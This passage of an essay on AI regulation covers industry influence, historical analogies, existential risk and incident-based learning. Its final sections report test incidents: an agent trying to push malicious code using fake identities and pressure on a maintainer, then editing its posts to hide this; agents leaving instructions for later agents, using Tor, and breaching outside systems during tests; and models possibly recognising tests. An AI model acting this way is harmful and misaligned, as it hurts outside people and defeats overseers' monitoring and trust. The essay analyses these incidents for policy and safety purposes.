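Casper and colleagues' sharper complaint about the 2024 article on evidence-based policy is that five of its seventeen authors had company positions that it did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. They should have disclosed this. Yet two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, then helped to produce the California report, whose title page again lists only their university. That report recommended new duties for the industry, which readers could not have predicted from the pair's business interests.

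One claim about industry influence, drawn partly from the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, is that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI consultations. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the claim, but only for written comments, and businesses that cite less evidence do not necessarily have less influence.

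Companies may have more influence in person. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry, and Leach argues that they shaped how legislators understood both AI and the government's role. This influence resembles ordinary lobbying more than manufactured doubt.

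### Does the "playbook" predict anything?

*The Corporate Playbook* (Snowdon, 2025) argues that the method of comparing industries with tobacco is flawed. Christopher Snowdon works for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank that has taken money from tobacco companies. His argument is about public health research, but it applies to AI too. Researchers have found the same political tactics in alcohol, gambling, baby formula, medicines and social media. Snowdon points to a list of 35 such papers, none of which compared harmful industries with harmless ones.

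Health campaigners also use these tactics. Snowdon counts five of the six standard "tobacco" tactics in the charity ASH's campaign for England's smoking ban, including building alliances, splitting its opponents and threatening legal action. He adds that industries win some fights and lose others with the same tactics, so the tactics cannot explain the results.

If harmless industries ask for more evidence almost as often as harmful ones, the request is only weak evidence of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 industries sell something seriously harmful, and that 95 percent of the harmful industries and 90 percent of the harmless ones ask for more evidence when critics attack them. Then 19 harmful industries and 72 harmless ones ask for it. An industry that asks has a 21 percent chance of being harmful, barely higher than the 20 percent for all industries.

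Other behaviour can be much stronger evidence that an industry is harmful. Suppose 10 of the harmful industries hide research that points to harm, and only 2 of the harmless ones do. An industry caught hiding such research would then have an 83 percent chance of being harmful. Snowdon accepts that the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt was a distinctive strategy, and that some other industries, such as asbestos, similarly disputed evidence of harm. He is right that calling a company's request for evidence a tobacco tactic proves nothing. But the California report took from the comparison the need for rules that bring hidden research into the open, and his argument does not apply to those rules.

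### Other comparisons, other remedies

A different choice of history would have led to different advice. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) starts from commercial aviation and concludes that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (Dudley, 2024), an essay from George Washington University, looks at commercial aviation, biotechnology and the internet, and asks whether AI needs a new framework.

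Those three cases support different approaches. The United States licensed pilots and aircraft from the 1920s, divided oversight of biotechnology among existing agencies in the 1980s and left the internet largely alone in the 1990s. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the internet, but as a warning. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a student's program infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. By the time businesses moved online, the weaknesses were too deeply built in to remove.

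The same history can support opposite remedies. Lindsey concludes from the steamboat laws of 1838 to 1871 and the American food laws of 1906 that weak early rules fail and that regulators need expertise and independence. The same article also uses Britain's red flag law to warn against regulating too strictly and too early. The James Madison Institute (2026), an American think tank, cites steamboats and railways to support a "try first" approach.

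Comparisons with pollution emphasise how hard a technology is to remove. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* recommends educating the public about AI and adopting rules that tighten with risk, as in the EU, before people depend on AI as they do on plastic.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) begins with a case of concealment, as the California report does. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont linked low doses of what are now called forever chemicals to enlarged livers in rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. According to the essay, any comparison for AI is also "an argument about who should be in charge of it". Its own remedy is to separate measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept, so that officials can't adjust the measurement to suit the decision. The National Academy of Sciences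 gave regulators this advice in 1983, after American agencies in the 1970s had reached wildly different estimates of a chemical's danger from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses.

The essay admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a chemical stays the same while companies keep changing their models. But its advice, unlike the tobacco comparison, reveals a weakness in SB 53, which lets the same company choose how to measure its model's risks and decide how much risk is acceptable.

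## Existential risk and the limits of learning from harm

Investigators could work out what went wrong after a disaster just large enough to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, and legislators could then tighten the law. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, might leave nobody able to do either.

The delayed-learning argument is about societies that learned too slowly from harm, but a society could not learn from an existential catastrophe at all. Some people think this makes the case for early action much stronger, while others think it removes the evidence that the case depends on.

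### The case against trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A car theft affects one person, who can recover, while a genocide destroys a people for good. An existential disaster would affect everyone and would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

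People have learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes because these happen often and leave survivors. Bostrom argued that the usual method, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", cannot work for existential risks. Societies would have to foresee them and make sacrifices in advance to prevent them. He doubted they would do so readily, because people find it hard to fear something that has never happened and each country gets only a small part of the benefit of protecting the whole world.

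Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, had made a related argument thirty years earlier. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology had changed the basis of ethics because its effects now reach far into the future, so people have a duty to find out what those effects will be. In his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he added a rule for cases where they cannot find out. If a technology might do irreparable harm, he thought the worst forecast should count for more than the hoped-for benefits (Philopedia, *The Imperative of Responsibility*). He called this the "heuristics of fear". He thought nobody has the right to stake humanity's existence on an improvement it could do without.

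Jonas also defended people who raise alarms. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would therefore be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well. The year 2000 computer bug is a good example of such a case. But this defence protects false prophets as well as true ones, since in both cases the disaster doesn't happen. Jonas's rule also had a troubling side. He considered whether stopping an ecological crisis might require tyranny and a "noble lie" to the public, and critics accused him of authoritarianism.

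### What delay costs when the loss is permanent

For a harm that people can recover from, such as the 5 units of damage a year in the earlier worked example, the total damage from delaying a rule is the yearly harm times the number of years of delay. Even a late rule stops any further damage.

An irreversible disaster does all its damage at once, and none beforehand. If it has a 1 percent chance of happening each year without a rule, the chance that it happens within n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

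| Years before the rule | Recoverable harm: damage done | Irreversible disaster: chance that the rule comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 100 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 250 | 39.5% |

A late rule is still worth having if the disaster has not yet happened, but once it has, no rule can prevent the loss or make up for it.

The two kinds of harm also leave different evidence. After twenty years, the recoverable harm has done 100 units of damage, which researchers can measure. The irreversible risk has probably done none, and a safe technology would have the same record. Suppose someone starts out thinking the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or zero. After twenty years without a disaster, they should still think there is a 45 percent chance that it is 1 percent. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence against the risk of a rare disaster than against a harm that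 would hurt people every week.

### Small chances of enormous losses

Under the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, a regulator should restrict a technology if p, the chance that it is seriously harmful, is greater than B ÷ (H + B). With B = 40 and H = 100, the threshold is 29 percent. It falls to 0.4 percent if H is 10,000, and to one in 25,000 if H is a million. Bostrom points out that the harm is even greater if future generations count. If H is infinite, any chance above zero justifies any restriction.

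Critics object that this reasoning would justify almost anything, since a person with enough imagination can think of some way any technology might end the world. Bostrom's own list shows how hard it is to separate plausible risks from far-fetched ones. He ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct roughly by probability, and put the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in above a badly programmed superintelligence. The same reasoning also counts against holding back AI, since doing so might leave humanity without the tool it needs to stop an engineered pandemic. If that loss is infinite too, the calculation gives no answer.

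In 2006 Cass Sunstein, a critic of strong precaution, proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks. He accepted that officials should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even when they cannot reliably estimate how likely it is. But they should still consider costs, choose the cheapest measure that works, and check that it doesn't create a catastrophic risk of its own. Comparing policies in this way rules out the most extreme conclusions and will usually favor a cheap safeguard over a ban.

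Another reply is to set a minimum standard of evidence, which can be lower for investigating a danger than for restricting a technology. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and the test went ahead. Physicists have similarly reassured themselves about particle accelerators by noting that cosmic rays collide in nature at far higher energies. In both cases people used theory and natural comparisons instead of trial and error to learn about an existential risk, and the investigation cost almost nothing.

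Most people who worry about AI do not base their concern on tiny probabilities. In one survey, machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to such estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor an exact model, so their guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

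This objection is much more damaging than the one about tiny chances. With B = 40 and H = 10,000, someone who puts p at 5 percent should restrict AI and someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should allow it, and neither can show that the other is wrong. But a number that nobody can justify could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether it is zero and that research might settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. AI is harder to measure because companies keep changing it.

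### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 *Nature* urged readers in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price replied that people could care about both, but the critics worry that attention is limited and that AI companies gain from directing it at the future.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the 1953 meeting of tobacco executives at the Plaza Hotel. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decisions, thinks AI executives have reversed the tobacco strategy of calling for more research. In his view, they talk up dangers that may never come, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have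 built.

Kayser-Bril's evidence comes mostly from 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing new language models, but no company paused. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the United States. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later.

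The sequence of events does not fit Kayser-Bril's theory well. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the causes of extinction in 2002, 13 years before OpenAI was founded, and many scientists with no AI company to protect signed the 2023 warning. The final AI Act of 2024 was also tougher on the makers of the most powerful models than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no special duties for them. The Commission did propose delaying parts of the act, but not until November 2025, citing competitiveness and simpler rules. Kayser-Bril offers no internal document like "doubt is our product", and he thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked than planned it together.

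*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical paper from January 2025, finds similar gaps in the general argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from those harms. But it doubts that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk brought in money, that money would not necessarily draw attention away from present harms.

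Von der Leyen's speech is the best evidence for Kayser-Bril's view. A politician who treats the main danger as a future one, and voluntary promises as a good answer to it, has less reason to pass binding rules now. This criticism of voluntary promises is fair, and many people who fear extinction agree with it.

### What the experiments found

The distraction claim also implies a prediction about ordinary people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

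Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

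The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of things they tested.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
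| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

People who read about extinction became a little more worried about it. Their concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment it rose. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

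The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, about a twentieth of the scale. It narrowly missed the usual cutoff for significance after the correction, so it was worth testing again. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

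The participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage might do. The experiments also leave out the people Kayser-Bril is worried about. A member of the public can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, staff and money, and can work on only so many bills. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes made a suitably modest claim to the University of Zurich, that warnings about the distant future need not make people less alert to today's harms.

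Legislators' records are a better test than surveys of whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and in the United States they show little sign of it. New York and California, for example, have passed laws on both companion bots, a present harm, and frontier models. They might have done more about present harms if extinction had never come up, but nobody has measured this.

Talk of extinction may not hold public attention well enough to crowd out other concerns about AI. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to win public support for regulating AI, argues that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, while nearer harms such as lost jobs raise concern. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

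### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason not to organise policy around extinction. They think AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, which may change almost everything but will take decades to do so. Factories got little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Self-driving cars took over twenty years of tests on real roads. If AI spreads at that pace, people will have time to find and correct its faults.

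They apply this to the most famous story about misaligned AI, in which a system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system might also behave well until it had power and then turn on people, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

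Narayanan and Kapoor propose a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They would secure hospitals and power grids against hackers, screen orders for synthetic DNA, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. These measures help whether or not superintelligence is possible. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help against a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and make everyone depend on a single line of defence. They add that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

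Part of this has held up since 2025. They noted that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Their 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that economic growth was still average and American unemployment was below 5 percent.

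But slow diffusion protects people only where organisations control access to the technology. A teenager can start confiding in a chatbot tonight, without the years-long process a hospital goes through to adopt a diagnostic tool. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI had not yet spread rapidly in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. By October of that year ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI estimated that some of them were discussing suicidal plans with it. In their sequel, Narayanan and Kapoor concede a second exception, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

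Their predictions about what AI can do look weaker still. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be false. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their argument never depended on slow progress in the laboratory, because they think the risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. That answer has become harder to maintain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk" and that risks were now emerging during development itself.

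Resilience also has to be built before it can protect anyone. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". The sequel is gloomier, describing the American government's efforts on resilience as underwhelming and saying that it has not acted even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. People who use the normal-technology view as a reason to relax overlook that it depends on governments doing work they have mostly neglected.

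### Acting before the disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known recent case for drastic action in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI systems without understanding them, that a superhuman system would have goals its makers never intended, and that its makers would have only one chance to get it right. They want governments to stop the work worldwide.

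Their most important historical comparisons are with difficult engineering, not with cigarettes. Engineers cannot repair most space probes after launch, and at Chernobyl a reactor went out of control faster than its operators could respond. These cases support Bostrom's point that some problems allow no second try, but they are not evidence that governments act too slowly, which is what the delayed-learning argument is about.

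The delays over tobacco and the other harms could strengthen the case for acting early on existential risk. Congress took 15 years to put a warning on cigarettes, although doctors were seeing thousands of new lung cancer patients. It seems unlikely to act faster on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, especially if a powerful industry objects. A government that normally waits for victims would have to break that habit to prevent an existential disaster, and the past shows how strong the habit is. Foresight alone may not be enough either, since, as Bostrom notes, people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

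This is a good argument about how long governments take to act, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. The delays in the histories start from the first strong evidence of harm, and researchers disagree about whether any such evidence exists for extinction by AI. Governments have also been less passive than the argument implies. The EU and California adopted mild rules on the most powerful models before any of them had caused a catastrophe, whereas every rule on cigarettes came after smoking had harmed people.

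Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the history of encryption controls. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who released his code. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide from the police. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that strict controls on AI would have to keep growing as models became cheaper to train, and would become a permanent power over what people may build and publish.

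Someone who follows Bostrom could answer that the encryption mistake was reversible and extinction is not. This difference justifies accepting more false alarms than usual. But a worldwide halt would be much harder to undo than export rules on software, and even the warning label on saccharin lasted 23 years.

### Learning from small incidents

If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, societies could learn about the large failures without suffering them. In an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller says he thinks a disaster that kills many people is much more likely than one that kills everyone. Survivors could learn from a partial disaster, but learning from a failed test would involve far less harm.

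AISI had such a failure in July 2026, while testing seven models on simulated computer networks where an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off misuse filters to see the most the models could do. In ten of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations.

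| | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

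This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's robot that steals paperclips, and the testers responded as the two would expect. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, told the public a week later and paused its riskiest tests. It learned from the mistake quickly, and within two months, by 1 October, it had added tighter internet controls and live monitoring and could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

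The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, but no one was watching the runs as they happened. AISI noticed on the 28th only because one agent used Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in a series of incidents that year, which also involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

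Some warnings go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August, when it was gathering records for an outside reviewer. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Cigarette makers never searched their records so thoroughly for harm and then published the result, but nobody could learn from the January case in the seven months before Anthropic found it.

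Testers will also miss rare behaviour. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, so 43 runs were plenty to reveal the problem. If a later model did the same in one run in 1,000, testers would have only an 11 percent chance of seeing it in 122 runs. Across ten million runs by ordinary users, it would happen about 10,000 times.

The hardest problem is interpreting an incident. Olli Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often used faulty reasoning to conclude that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved in similar ways. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure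 even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any warning sign by saying that the model was playing along with a test.

An improvement can be as hard to interpret as a failure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, but disagree about why. Better training may have worked, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested. If the training worked, developers learned from a small incident in time, but if the models learned to recognise the test, developers would have less warning of a larger failure than they had in July.
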